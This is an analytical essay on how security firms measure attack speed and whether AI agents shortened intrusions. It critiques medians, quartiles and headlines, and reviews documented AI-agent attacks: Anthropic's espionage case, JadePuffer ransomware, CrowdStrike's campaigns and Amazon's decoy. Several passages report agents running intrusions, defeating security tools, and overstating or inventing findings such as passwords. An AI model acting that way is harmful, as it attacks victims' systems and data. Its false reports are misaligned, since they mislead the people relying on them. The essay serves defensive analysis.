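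Missing records can also distort dwell times, though they affect the median less than an average. Mandiant found that intrusions involving one stealthy espionage tool lasted 393 days on average, while many organisations keep activity logs for only 90 days, so investigators may be unable to tell when such an intrusion began. If they record a 393-day intrusion as lasting 90 days, it still falls in the upper half of the cases and the median does not change, but an average would be much too low.

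Dwell times also differ between firms. Sophos, another security company, reported a median dwell time of 11 days for ransomware attacks in 2021, down from 18 the year before (Sophos, 2022). Ransomware made up 73% of the incidents in its survey, a far larger share than in Mandiant's investigations.

### From eight hours to 22 seconds

Hand-off time applies to attacks that two criminal groups divide between them. The first group specialises in breaking in, often by tricking large numbers of people into installing malicious software. The second takes over the access and does the serious damage, such as stealing data or deploying ransomware. Mandiant found this arrangement in 9% of its 2025 investigations, up from 4% in 2022. If the estimate of 412 cases is right, the 22-second median is based on fewer than 40 intrusions.

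Hand-off time runs from the first group's earliest activity on the victim's systems to the earliest activity that investigators can attribute to the second group. Either activity can be automated. If the first group's software automatically installs the second group's, the hand-off is complete, even if nobody in the second group is working at the time.

Mandiant describes several ways criminals arrange a hand-off. Traditionally, the first group breaks in, advertises the access on an underground forum and waits for a buyer. Sometimes the second group advertises instead, offering a share of the profits, typically 20% to 50%, to anyone who can get it into a suitable organisation. When the two groups have a standing partnership, the hand-off generally takes less than 30 seconds.

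Most of the eight hours in 2022 was therefore probably spent finding a buyer. Mandiant attributes the fall in hand-off time to closer cooperation between groups, and Kutscher adds that the first group increasingly installs its partner's preferred software during the original infection. A group that has agreed the sale in advance can hand over access without waiting for a buyer.

The fall is so large, a factor of more than 1,300, partly because the figure is a median. Suppose that an advertised sale takes ten hours and a prearranged hand-off takes 20 seconds. If the share of hand-offs that are prearranged rises from 40% to 60%, the median falls from ten hours to 20 seconds, even though neither kind of deal has become faster. The real times must vary more than this, because Mandiant says that the interval has fallen steadily since 2023, but a modest change in how criminals do business can still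 change the median enormously.

A victim can have longer than 22 seconds to prevent harm even when the hand-off takes only 22 seconds. In one intrusion that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the hand-off came about 70 minutes after the first infection, and the second group began working in the network by hand about 45 minutes later. (Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives 70 minutes as the time from infection to hands-on work, which omits the 45 minutes after the hand-off.) The second group still had to steal passwords, move through the network, copy terabytes of data and destroy the backups before it deployed its ransomware.

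The faster hand-off still makes defenders' work harder. When access took hours to sell, a security team could clean the one infected machine before the sale and leave the seller with nothing to offer. Now the second group may have its own way in from the start. Mandiant says security teams should aim to remove the intruders before hands-on work begins, but the second group chooses when to begin. The median time from hand-off to hands-on work would be more useful to defenders than the 22-second hand-off time.

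Another of Mandiant's cases shows that a security team can still stop an attack after a hand-off. A criminal group took over access from a specialist, stole a large amount of customer data and deployed ransomware. While the victim was recovering, the same specialist got in again through an unrelated infected program and passed the access to a different group. The second group moved to other machines, but the security team, already on high alert, removed it within two hours of its arrival.

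### Mandiant on AI's part in 2025

Mandiant does not present either figure as an effect of AI. It attributes the faster hand-offs to cooperation and ordinary automation, and software can install other software without an AI model. Mandiant also says it does not consider 2025 the year in which "breaches were the direct result of AI", because the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from human and systemic failures.

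Mandiant reports that attackers use AI to work faster, especially in the early stages, when they research targets, write convincing messages and develop malicious software. Much of this work happens before initial access, so dwell time and hand-off time don't capture it, and neither does breakout time. Mandiant also investigated one case in which malicious software used an AI tool already installed on the victim's machine to help find files worth stealing. This happened after the compromise, but the published account doesn't compare the time taken with and without the tool.

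All of these cases date from 2025 or earlier. They cannot show what happened in 2026, when CrowdStrike saw intrusions by AI agents multiply.

### Dwell time and the detection window

The detection window ends when the attacker causes the intended harm. Dwell time is close to this window only when the attacker announces the harm at once. Ransomware cases revealed by the attacker fit this condition most closely, and their median dwell time was five days in both 2024 and 2025. On this evidence, the detection window for ransomware did not shrink between those years.

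That evidence is thin, probably covering about 45 cases in 2024 and two dozen in 2025. It leaves out every gang that defenders stopped before the ransom note. Mandiant also records times in days, so shortening an attack from 20 hours to two might not change its data.

For data theft, dwell time can be far longer than the window. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) reports that in the fastest cases intruders stole data 72 minutes after getting in. A victim who discovers such an intrusion after nine days, the median for victims who found the intruder themselves, is far too late to prevent the theft. If the intruder had taken five hours instead, the victim would still have been too late, and the dwell time would still have been nine days. A ransom demand ends the dwell time by alerting the victim, but it does not always come promptly. In one series of thefts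 in 2025, Mandiant found a significant delay between the first theft of data and the ransom demands.

Attackers could therefore become several times faster at stealing data while median dwell time stayed the same, or rose because Mandiant had taken on more espionage cases. Median dwell time does show how slowly many victims discover intruders. More than half of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025 went undiscovered for over a week, too long for the victims to stop a theft whether it took an hour or a day.

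## Unit 42's time to data theft, and the claim that AI shortened it

Time to exfiltration measures how soon after a break-in the intruder steals data, which dwell time does not capture. Unit 42 investigated more than 750 incidents for Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) and found that this time fell from 285 minutes in 2024 to 72 minutes in 2025. The company attributes much of the drop to AI.

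Both numbers describe only the fastest quarter of cases. The median in 2025 was two days, about the same as in 2024 and 2023.

| Year | A quarter of thefts happened within | Median | Thefts within one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 15 hours | 9 days | – |
| 2023 | – | 2 days | – |
| 2024 | 285 minutes | About 2 days | 19% |
| 2025 | 72 minutes | 2 days | 22% |

The medians for 2021 and 2023 come from Palo Alto Networks' *Today's Attack Trends* (2024). Unit 42's *Global Incident Response Report 2025* (2025) gives the 15-hour figure and most of the 2024 figures.

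### The fastest quarter of cases

The fastest quarter of thefts took 72 minutes or less, and 22% took less than an hour.

The last column of the table shows a much smaller change than the quartile does. Out of every 100 thefts in 2024, ranked from fastest to slowest, 19 took less than an hour and the 25th took 285 minutes, so only about six fell between those two times. In 2025, 22 took less than an hour and the 25th took 72 minutes. The number completed within 72 minutes therefore rose by at most six. The quartile fell by three-quarters because so few thefts in 2024 took between one and five hours that a few more fast ones could lower it sharply.

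Chance could account for some of this. Unit 42 doesn't say how many incidents had a measured time to exfiltration. Suppose it had a time for all of the roughly 750 incidents in the latest report and the 500 in the previous one. If these were random samples and nothing had changed, the share of thefts within an hour would differ by three points or more about one time in five. The real samples must be smaller, since many incidents involve no data theft, and that makes a chance difference of this size more likely. The report also labels the 72 minutes as a figure for calendar year 2025, although the 750 cases run from October 2024 to September 2025.

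Still, the first quartile fell faster in 2025 than before. It fell by about a third a year between 2021 and 2024, and at that rate it would have reached about 195 minutes in 2025. Instead it fell to 72 minutes, which is the best sign in Unit 42's figures that something changed that year, though it concerns a minority of intrusions.

It is also unclear when the measurement ends. Unit 42 measures up to "confirmed data theft", which could mean when the first file leaves the network or when the last one does. The difference can matter a lot to defenders. In the law firm case that CrowdStrike described, the attempted theft went on for more than an hour.

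### How 72 minutes became the time for all attacks

The simplification began with Palo Alto Networks itself. In the first paragraph of its press release, *Adversaries leverage AI to accelerate attacks, exploiting identity weakness and enterprise complexity* (2026), the company credits attackers' use of AI with "accelerating attack speeds by 4x over the past year". It doesn't limit the claim to the fastest attacks until later in the release. Its blog post has the headline "Attacks Now 4x Faster", with the same qualification in the text.

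Some news outlets dropped the qualification altogether. TechRadar's *AI is helping hackers make new malware faster and more complex* said AI had cut the time to steal data from five hours to 72 minutes. BusinessWorld's *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds* applied the fall from 285 minutes to attackers in general. Its headline also gave 72 minutes as the time to breach a system, although the 72 minutes begin after the breach. Salivio (2026), in *AI-fuelled cyber attacks now steal data in 72 minutes*, left the qualification out of the headline but mentioned "the fastest intrusions" in the first sentence.

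The difference matters to, for example, a security team that needs 24 hours to detect and contain an intruder. If every theft happened within 72 minutes, the team would never prevent one. With the times Unit 42 reports, it would be too late in at least a quarter of cases and early enough in about half. A team that believed the headlines might reasonably give up on responding to intrusions and spend its whole budget on keeping intruders out.

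However, many victims take much longer than 24 hours to detect an intrusion. Unit 42's median dwell time in 2024 was seven days, while the median time to data theft was two days. Faster theft would have made little difference to many of these victims, as to many of Mandiant's.

### Unit 42's evidence that AI was responsible

The 2026 report gives several examples of criminals using AI, but none shows that AI shortened the time to data theft. In one ransomware case, investigators recovered scripts with unusually thorough comments and templated variants, which suggested that an AI model had helped to write them. The scripts ran across hundreds of machines and must have saved the intruders time, but equally good scripts written without AI would have done the same. Unit 42 does not estimate how long the gang would have taken to write such scripts itself.

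Other examples concern what happened after the theft. One criminal had stolen sensitive data without a plan for extortion, and asked an AI model to write one. The criminal recorded a threat video in bed, visibly drunk, reading the model's words from a screen. In another case, negotiators noticed that an extortionist's replies were suspiciously uniform in tone, grammar and timing. AI may have made both criminals more effective at extortion, but it could not have sped up the thefts that came before.

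Unit 42 acknowledges that much of attackers' AI use takes place on their own machines, which is "beyond our ability to directly observe". It also says attackers reached "routine operational use" of AI in 2025 while they were "still early" in adopting it.

Some of its staff were more cautious later in 2026. In Unit 42's *AI, Automation and Attacks*, Andy Piazza, a senior director of threat intelligence, said the firm had seen no "meaningful shift in capabilities" and that media coverage made AI-enabled campaigns look more common than they were. His colleague Richard Emerson saw a larger role for AI, citing an agent that had worked through a whole extortion operation with some human involvement. Both agreed that attackers were using AI to speed up familiar methods.

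Unit 42 has since described a case with much firmer evidence of AI use. According to *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, the attacker admitted during negotiations to using advanced models, and investigators found traces of several AI agents working in parallel. The operation took less than 10 hours. Unit 42 says human teams would normally have needed around two weeks, while Sam Rubin, who leads its consulting work, gave CyberScoop an estimate of "at least 10 days" for what appears to be the same attack. That makes the AI-assisted attack 34 times as fast by the first estimate and 24 times as fast by the second.

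Both estimates of T0, the time the attack would have taken without AI, are informed guesses, because nobody watched a human team attack the same network. It is also unclear whether they count calendar days or eight-hour working days, which alone would change the answer by a factor of three. The case is good evidence that an attacker used AI to work quickly, but it happened after the period covered by the 72-minute figure, so it cannot explain that figure.

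### The 25-minute simulation

In its 2025 report, Unit 42 also cited a simulated ransomware attack in which its researchers used generative AI at every stage and stole data in 25 minutes. They said this was about 100 times faster than an attack without AI.

The figure for "without AI" was the two-day median from Unit 42's real investigations in 2024. The researchers did not report running the same simulation without AI, so the gap between the two times reflects every difference between a simulation and a real attack, as well as any effect of AI. A real intruder may sleep, work on several victims at once, or spend a day finding out what a company does and where it keeps its valuable files. Researchers in a simulation have no reason to wait and may already know what they are looking for.

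The result also depends heavily on which real cases serve as the baseline. The 25-minute simulated attack was 115 times as fast as a two-day theft, but only 11 times as fast as one that took 285 minutes, the cutoff for the quickest quarter of thefts in 2024. Nearly a fifth of real thefts that year took less than an hour, and the simulated attack was 2.4 times as fast as a 60-minute theft. Some of the real intruders probably used AI too, so the baseline was not strictly "without AI".

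A fair test would have researchers attack identical copies of the network with and without AI, ideally with different people in each group so that nobody has seen the network before. That would isolate AI's contribution in the laboratory, but it would not show how much AI helps criminals in practice.

Palo Alto Networks' claims about the 25 minutes grew stronger as it repeated the figure. Its *Unit 42 Develops Agentic AI Attack Framework* (2025) described the hundredfold increase as "powered entirely by AI". The same post linked the fall in time to exfiltration from nine days to two to the arrival of AI, though that fall was already complete in 2023. It also called these figures averages, but they are medians, and the average can be far higher than the median in data like this. In September 2025, Palo Alto Networks (2025) wrote that some attacks achieve their objectives "in as little as 25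 minutes". If that number came from the simulation, the company had presented a laboratory result as a finding about real attacks.

The 2026 report presents the fall to 72 minutes as real-world confirmation of the simulation, but the two comparisons have little in common. The simulation result compares a laboratory exercise with the median of real cases, while the fall to 72 minutes compares the fastest quarter of real cases with the fastest quarter a year earlier. Both show that attacks can be fast, but the 2024 cases had already shown that.

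### Preparation time and time inside the network

Other security companies have made similar claims. Microsoft's October 2026 report, which covers July 2025 to June 2026, says AI has cut the time needed for data theft, the search for passwords and lateral movement from "days to minutes", according to Coker. Microsoft says the methods are not new, but their greater scale and speed create an immediate problem for defenders.

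These activities all take place inside the victim's network, so the claim bears directly on the detection window. But Coker's account gives no median, no number of cases and no comparable time for attackers without AI. If the claim describes typical attacks, it is also hard to reconcile with other firms' figures. CrowdStrike's average time for criminals to begin lateral movement was already 48 minutes in 2024, while Unit 42's median time to data theft was still two days in 2025. Microsoft may mean the best cases, or an intruder's entire movement through a network rather than the first step. In the opening pages, Microsoft applies "days to minutes" even more broadly, to the entire "security cycle", which seems to include how attackers find flaws and how defenders respond.

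Sophos made a similar claim in July 2026 in *AI Is Compressing Cyberattack Timelines and Targeting Ungoverned AI Identities* (2026), where its chief technology officer, John Peterson, said, "What has changed is the clock." Its main evidence was a campaign in which an attacker used about a dozen AI agents to write and test tools for getting past security software. The agents produced nearly 80 modules in a few days, work that Sophos says would have taken a human weeks.

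That is a saving in preparation time. Suppose a gang spends 21 days building its tools and then two days inside a victim's network before it steals anything. If AI cuts the preparation to three days, the total falls from 23 days to five. The gang can attack far more victims in a year, but its time to exfiltration is still two days, so each victim has as long as before to detect and contain it.

Better preparation can still hurt defenders by delaying detection. The tools in the Sophos case were meant to avoid detection, so if they had worked, they would have lengthened the detection time (D) in the condition D + C < H rather than shortened the time to harm (H). Sophos says it studied the tools and defeated them before the attacker could use them more widely.

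Preparation and intrusion can also overlap. In the Sophos campaign, the attacker did this development work inside a Sophos customer's network. In that customer's incident record, several days of building and testing would count as time in the network, even though the attacker was preparing for attacks elsewhere.

Claims about newly disclosed software flaws also concern the time before a break-in. Unit 42 says that attackers begin scanning for a new flaw within 15 minutes of its announcement. For flaws with published, working demonstration code, CrowdStrike reports that 88% of the exploitation it saw in the first half of 2026 came within 48 hours of the code's release. CrowdStrike expects AI to shorten these times further, but says that the pattern "predates the emergence of frontier AI models". Frontier models therefore cannot have started the trend, although they may be adding to it now.

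### Other reasons for faster theft

The same objection applies to the longer record of data theft. Median time to exfiltration fell from nine days to two between 2021 and 2023, when few intruders can have had much help from AI. Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Incident Response Report 2024* (2024) attributed attackers' greater efficiency to specialised teams, processes and playbooks, and mentioned AI only as something from which attackers "may benefit". A year later the firm listed generative AI as a cause alongside ordinary automation and ransomware that criminals can rent. By 2026, AI was the most prominent cause it gave. Attackers certainly used more AI over those years, but Unit 42's case data still had no comparison group.

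Stolen credentials are a strong alternative explanation for the shorter times. Unit 42 found weaknesses in accounts and access rights in nearly 90% of its 2025 investigations. An intruder who can log in as a trusted employee may already have access to the data and can skip much of the usual work. In one 2024 case, a criminal group deceived a service provider's help desk and gained control of a powerful account within 40 minutes. Unit 42 doesn't mention AI in its description of that case.

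The growth of online business software could have a similar effect, because a thief with a valid login may need only to download the data. Such services were relevant to 18% of Unit 42's cases in 2024 and 23% in 2025. This shift is probably too small to explain the whole change. Five more cases in every hundred would produce three more thefts within an hour only if such rapid theft were about 60 percentage points more likely in cases involving these services than in other cases. If it were 20 points more likely, the shift would explain only one of the three extra thefts.

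Ordinary automation can also make theft very fast. A script that copies every record from a known service needs no AI model to choose its next step. Specialisation saves time too, as the fall in Mandiant's hand-off time shows. Microsoft says criminals who specialise in access, stolen passwords or ransomware are becoming more efficient by working together, and that AI is "likely to compound this trend".

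Better logging could shorten or lengthen the measured times even if the attacks stayed the same. If a company starts recording data that leaves its network, investigators may date a theft to the first day of the intrusion instead of the third, which shortens the measured time. If the company keeps login records for longer, they may find that the intruder arrived a week earlier than they would have thought, which lengthens it.

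Unit 42's choice of cases also matters. The firm says that its clients have tended to become larger and better defended, and that it emphasised cases that reveal emerging trends. It also corrected some of its analysis because investigations of two software flaws were overrepresented. A single campaign against many similar victims could likewise add dozens of fast thefts to one year's data. The share of extortion cases in which criminals encrypted files also fell from 92% to 78%, and intruders who don't intend to encrypt anything can go straight to stealing data.

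AI may still have contributed, including through some of these other explanations. It may have written the message that tricked an employee into giving up a password, or the script that then copied the files. In the first case, the password would save the intruder just as much time inside the network if it had been stolen some other way, so AI would contribute by making such intrusions more common.

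### Data that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts a different pattern in incident records.

| Explanation | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| AI makes intruders faster | The same groups speed up after they adopt AI, against similar victims and with similar ways in |
| More intruders use stolen credentials | Such cases become more common, but times for each way in stay about the same |
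| Ordinary automation | Times fall where the same fixed series of steps recurs from victim to victim |
| Criminals specialise more | Times fall mainly where one group takes over access from another |
| Better logging | Times change at companies that improved their logs and not at others |

To look for these patterns, a firm would need to record, for each incident, how the intruder got in, when the theft began and ended, what kind of system held the data, how complete the logs were, and whether a second group was involved. It would also need to include intrusions that defenders stopped before any theft, because leaving them out distorts the times just as it does for breakout time.

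The hardest item to record is whether the intruder used AI. A simple yes or no would be misleading, because investigators may find no trace of AI even when the intruder used it. Suppose that 40 of 100 intruders use AI and take two hours to steal data, while the other 60 take ten hours. If investigators spot the AI in only half of the 40 cases, the "no AI" group will include 20 intruders who used it, and its average will be eight hours. The measured saving is then six hours instead of eight. But if AI is easiest to spot when an agent works very fast, investigators will miss the slower AI-assisted intrusions and overestimate the saving.

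Times for individual steps would help show whether an attacker used an AI agent, especially the pause after a step fails. An ordinary script typically stops or moves on to whatever its author planned next, and a human may need minutes or hours to think of something else. An AI agent can try a new approach almost at once, so short pauses after unexpected failures would be stronger evidence of an agent than a short total time, which a script or a lucky login could also produce.

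Following the same criminal group before and after it adopts AI would be better than comparing groups that use AI with groups that don't, because the early adopters may already have been faster. But the group might also have gained experience or obtained better passwords over the same period, and only a controlled comparison can properly account for that.

Unit 42 could start with the records it already has. It publishes the share of intrusions that began with phishing, software flaws and other ways in for each year since 2021. It could also publish each year's number of cases, and the median and first quartile of time to exfiltration, for each way in. If the first quartile fell sharply between 2024 and 2025 for every way in, a change in how intruders got in could not be the main reason, and the case that AI shortened the time would be stronger. If it fell only in the overall figures, a change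 in the mix of intrusions would be the more likely reason.

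## Intrusions run by AI agents, timed

In a few intrusions, investigators have good evidence that an AI agent did much of the work, and they have published some of its timings to the second. None of these cases has a matching attack by the same people without AI, so T0, the time they would have needed without it, is always missing or a guess.

### The espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected attackers using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

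The evidence of AI use is strong because the attackers used Anthropic's own product, and the company could analyse the volume and pattern of their requests. Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work and people did the rest. People chose the targets and approved the riskiest steps, making perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign, according to Anthropic's shorter summary.

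The share of work an AI agent does in an intrusion does not measure how much elapsed time it saves, because the agent may work faster or slower than the hacker. Suppose a hacker would need 10 hours alone, and an agent takes over 90% of the work, leaving the hacker with one hour. If the agent does its part in two hours, the intrusion takes three hours, seven fewer than before. If the agent needs 20 hours, the intrusion takes 21. In both cases the hacker saves nine hours of labour, which can be spent on other victims.

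Anthropic gives times for two parts of the campaign. In its example of finding and exploiting a weakness, the agent worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes. In its example of taking data from a database, the agent worked for two to six hours and the human for five to twenty minutes. The human spent those minutes reviewing the agent's findings and approving the next step, so the times don't compare how fast a human and an agent do the same work.

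If the low figures belong together, and so do the high ones, people accounted for 3% to 5% of the working time in these examples. That is well below 10% to 20% of the effort, perhaps because the examples leave out choosing targets and building the attack software. At those rates, an operator with nothing else to do could have supervised around 20 tasks at once. The real number was probably lower because the attackers had to check Claude's results carefully. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, including passwords that did not work.

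Neither example gives the defenders' detection window. The first timing starts before the break-in and ends after it. The second starts when the agent already has working passwords and includes the time spent sorting the stolen data. Two to six hours is also not especially fast. In a quarter of the data thefts that Unit 42 investigated in 2025, the intruder took the data within 72 minutes of breaking in.

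Anthropic says the AI's work would have taken a human team "vast amounts of time", but doesn't estimate how much. The attackers mostly used freely available security-testing tools, and their own software mainly connected those tools to the model. The campaign therefore fits the claim that AI helps attackers carry out known methods. The best-documented saving is in labour, and it is unknown how much sooner any victim lost its data.

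### JadePuffer

In late June 2026, an attacker broke into an internet-facing server and moved to a second one that held live data. The attacker encrypted 1,342 configuration records on the second server, destroyed databases and left a ransom note. The cloud security company Sysdig published its analysis on 1 July, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *JadePuffer* (2026). Sysdig named the attacker JadePuffer and called the attack the first documented ransomware operation run from end to end by an AI model.

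Sysdig inferred the use of AI from what the attacker left behind. Paganini (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, lists four kinds of evidence:

- The attacker's code contained plain-language notes on its own aims, which people rarely bother to write in commands they will use once.
- The attacker diagnosed and corrected failures very quickly.
- The attacker responded sensibly to ordinary text that the target had planted.
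- The ransom note gave a Bitcoin address that appears as an example in Bitcoin's developer documentation, which AI models are likely to have seen many times in training.

The most quoted timing is of the second kind. After one step failed, the attacker took 31 seconds to send a working correction that addressed the cause. Michael Clark of Sysdig said no human could match that speed, according to CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*. Such a short pause after an unexpected failure is hard to explain without an agent.

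Fixing errors faster can also save a lot of time over a whole attack. If a human would need ten minutes to fix an error that an agent fixes in 31 seconds, an attack with 20 such errors would be over three hours shorter with the agent. The ten minutes and the 20 errors are hypothetical. Sysdig saw several quick corrections, and the attacker ran more than 600 separate pieces of code, but press accounts of Sysdig's report don't give the total time from break-in to encryption.

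"End to end" also needs qualifying. Clark told CyberScoop that a person had chosen the victim and set up the servers behind the operation. The agent logged in to the second server with a password that Sysdig never saw it steal, which suggests somebody had obtained it earlier. Any time spent getting the password would not appear in a record of this intrusion.

Expel, another security company, thought the coverage had overlooked the operator. In *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, Scholes (2026) quotes Expel's Aaron Walton, who said a human still directed the model and looked like an amateur. The operator had let the model encrypt a system without making sure anyone kept the key, and had not supplied a Bitcoin address for the ransom.

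The point about the key is well supported. Paganini reports that the attacker's software displayed the key once and never stored or sent it, so the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. The point about the address is less certain because Sysdig could not tell whether the operator controlled the wallet or the model had copied the address from a familiar example. The wallet is active and has received about 46 bitcoin over the years.

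Walton's reply rebuts the idea that the software picked its own victim, but it doesn't make the uplift smaller. If the operator was an amateur who could not have carried out this attack alone, there is no T0 to compare with, and AI's contribution was the whole attack. The uplift was greater for doing damage than for making money, since the victim lost data but the attacker had nothing to sell back. Clark concluded that the skill needed for a full ransomware operation had dropped "to whatever it costs to run an agent". This case supports that conclusion for wrecking a neglected server, since the weaknesses involved had been public for at least a year, but it is weaker support for running a profitable extortion business.

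The attack has no measured time to exfiltration, because nobody has confirmed that the attacker took any data. The agent wrote in its notes that it had already copied the databases elsewhere, but Sysdig could not verify this. Anthropic's experience with invented results gives investigators good reason not to treat an agent's notes as a record of what happened. *The Ransomware That Runs Itself* (Callahan, 2026) reports that the same attacker later used a second tool against the same systems.

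### Four campaigns with the agents' tools left in the open

On 21 October 2026 CrowdStrike published a report on four attackers it had traced between May and August. One worked in Chinese, one in Spanish and English, one in Russian and one in Indonesian, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a WIRED article. All four had left their attack software on openly accessible web servers, so CrowdStrike could examine it to see which models they used, rather than infer AI use from speed or style.

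The most precise times come from an intrusion into the network of an Argentine healthcare organisation. Columbus reports that the agent switched to a different approach 29 seconds after security controls blocked its first attempt at one step. Seventeen minutes after the switch, it had taken five scrambled passwords from the server that manages the network's accounts.

These 29 seconds are the time taken to recover from a failure, like JadePuffer's 31 seconds, and are unrelated to CrowdStrike's 29-minute average breakout time. Two attackers, studied by separate companies, recovered in about half a minute. This is some evidence that such recovery times are within the normal range for agents, although both companies presumably chose striking examples.

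The 17-minute figure is harder to interpret. The agent was already inside the network when timing began, so the figure is neither a breakout time nor a time to exfiltration. CrowdStrike did not have a person attempt the same step in the same network, so the time saved is unknown. A skilled intruder with good scripts might have needed five minutes or an hour. The stolen passwords were also still scrambled, so the attacker may have needed more time before using them.

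The outcomes are more informative about scale. The attacker behind this intrusion compromised at least 15 Argentine healthcare organisations and took credentials and medical records from at least one. In this campaign, one agent chose the next task and a second carried it out. The Chinese-speaking group compromised government targets in Brazil and Colombia. A human chose the course of action before the agent attacked.

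The other two groups had much simpler software and still succeeded. The Indonesian-speaking group was the least skilled of the four, yet it got into several Indonesian government sites and one Bangladeshi one. According to *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026), CrowdStrike concluded that such campaigns are limited mainly by the budget for running the model, rather than by the difficulty of the engineering. If that is right, comparing attack times would miss much of the uplift to these two groups, as it would for JadePuffer's operator.

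Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said that people did some of the early probing and then used AI to attack at scale, and that a human was still visible behind the agents. The attackers almost always used older models rather than the most advanced ones, so these times are a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 could do.

### A decoy attacked in under 13 minutes

Amazon runs decoy systems that look like real targets and record what attackers do. In July 2026 an agent completed "a full cyber attack" on one of them in 12 minutes 42 seconds, Amazon's CJ Moses told CrowdStrike's conference in September. The decoy recorded 94 events with no syntax errors, Columbus reports, and the agent could respond in less than half a second, too fast for a person to read the screen.

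Those details rule out a human typing, but not a script, since a well-tested script also makes no syntax errors and responds at once. The half-minute recoveries in the other two cases are better evidence of AI, even though they were some 60 times slower than the decoy agent's responses. Amazon may have had other grounds for identifying an agent, but the details Moses gave are not enough by themselves.

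The half-second responses also account for little of the attack's 12 minutes 42 seconds. Even if all 94 events had followed such a response, the responses would total only 47 seconds. The rest of the time was presumably spent waiting for commands to finish or for the model to produce its next step. If most of the waiting was for commands, a model that responded twice as fast might shorten the attack very little.

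A decoy has no defenders, no staff working late and no valuable data to search for, and its owners want attackers to get in. The time of 12 minutes 42 seconds is therefore closer to an attacker's best case than to a typical time to harm. But a decoy is better than a real network for comparing attackers, because many can attack the same target. If Amazon also published the times of human intruders and ordinary scripts on identical decoys, outsiders would have a far better baseline.

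### Command rate

Meyers measures speed by command rate when he contrasts an agent's 1,500 or so commands an hour with a person's dozens. Nicole (2026) reports in *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* that one agent, used by a group CrowdStrike calls Vault Panda, issued 1,100 commands in 58 minutes, or about one every three seconds.

Command rate is easy to record, and a very high rate is a useful sign that no person is typing. But it is seriously flawed as a measure of time saved, because many of the commands may achieve little. The time an attacker needs is the number of commands the job takes divided by the rate. Suppose an experienced hacker issues 50 commands an hour and needs 40 of them to reach the data, which takes 48 minutes. An agent that issues 1,500 an hour but needs 750, because it tries many approaches that fail, takes 30 minutes. Its command rate is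 30 times the hacker's, but it finishes the job only 1.6 times as fast. If it needs 1,500 commands, it takes an hour, which is 12 minutes longer than the hacker.

An agent's command rate can be a poor guide to how long its attack takes. If each event recorded in the attack on Amazon's decoy was one command, that agent ran about 444 commands an hour, less than a third of the rate Meyers gives, and still finished in under 13 minutes.

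Commands also vary in how much they do. A hacker can type one command that starts a script of a thousand actions, while an agent might carry out the same actions one at a time. Several agents working in parallel raise the total even if none of them reaches its own target sooner, and rapid failures count as much as successes.

Nobody outside the investigating company can easily check these figures, either. Anthropic first wrote that the attackers had made "thousands of requests per second", then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The first version overstated the rate by a factor of hundreds or more. Anthropic's numbers also aren't comparable with CrowdStrike's, because a request to a model is not the same as a command in a victim's network.

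A high command rate can help defenders. Suppose each command has a one in a thousand chance of setting off an alarm, independently of the others. An intruder who needs 40 commands has a 96% chance of finishing without an alarm. One who needs 750 has a 47% chance, and one who needs 1,100 has a 33% chance. This is one way to interpret the NCSC's remark that current agents are noisy. But an alarm is only useful if somebody acts on it in time. A Dutch security institute attacked by AI agents in September detected them within 19 minutes but needed more than a day to contain them.

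### What the published times cover

Google described another timed case in September 2026. A criminal group used a team of AI agents to collect thousands of credentials in under six hours, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). Google's John Hultquist said criminals would be drawn to attacks "that are faster than we can respond to". But six hours is the length of the whole campaign against many victims, and the time each victim had to react after a break-in may have ranged from minutes to hours.

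The published times for agents cover very different stretches of an attack.

| Case | Published time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's espionage case | 2–6 hours | Taking and sorting data from a database, with passwords already in hand |
| JadePuffer | 31 seconds | From a failed step to a working correction |
| Argentine healthcare organisation | 29 seconds | From a blocked attempt to a new approach |
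| Argentine healthcare organisation | 17 minutes | From the new approach to the theft of passwords |
| Google's credential thieves | Under 6 hours | A whole campaign against many victims |
| Unit 42's extortion case | Under 10 hours | A whole operation against one victim |
| Amazon's decoy | 12 min 42 s | A whole attack on a system with nothing to lose |

Only the last two figures come close to measuring the time from initial access to harm (H), and the decoy could not be harmed. Only Unit 42's case includes a numerical estimate of how long people would have taken, and that estimate is an informed guess. These seven figures don't support an average for agents or an estimate of how often a given security team would respond in time.

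It is not clear that any of these times required an agent. The criminals who stole data within five minutes of taking over an employee's account were faster than every complete attack in the table, though they took a shorter route. CrowdStrike's description of that case does not mention an agent.

### How investigators came to see these attackers

CrowdStrike could study its four attackers because they had carelessly left their tools exposed, and a similar case followed within days. On 29 October the company described a group linked to China that had used an agent framework called ARTEX against more than 200 organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). CrowdStrike followed one of the group's servers for 11 days as it attacked targets in at least 14 countries. The server sometimes exposed the attackers' tools, target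 lists and transcripts of what the agents did.

Attackers who secure their servers may be more skilled, and therefore faster, than those who leave them exposed, or they may tell their agents to work slowly to avoid notice. The exposed cases do not show which, so there is no way to correct the times for the missing attackers. At least some of the careless attackers are not amateurs. The group with the exposed ARTEX server carried out extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries.

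The other investigators each miss different kinds of attackers. Anthropic sees only those who use Claude, so an attacker running an open model on private machines would never appear in its records. It noticed this campaign because the activity went on long enough to trigger its detection systems. Amazon's decoy catches attackers who don't check their targets carefully, and is less likely to fool those who choose one valuable target and study it first.

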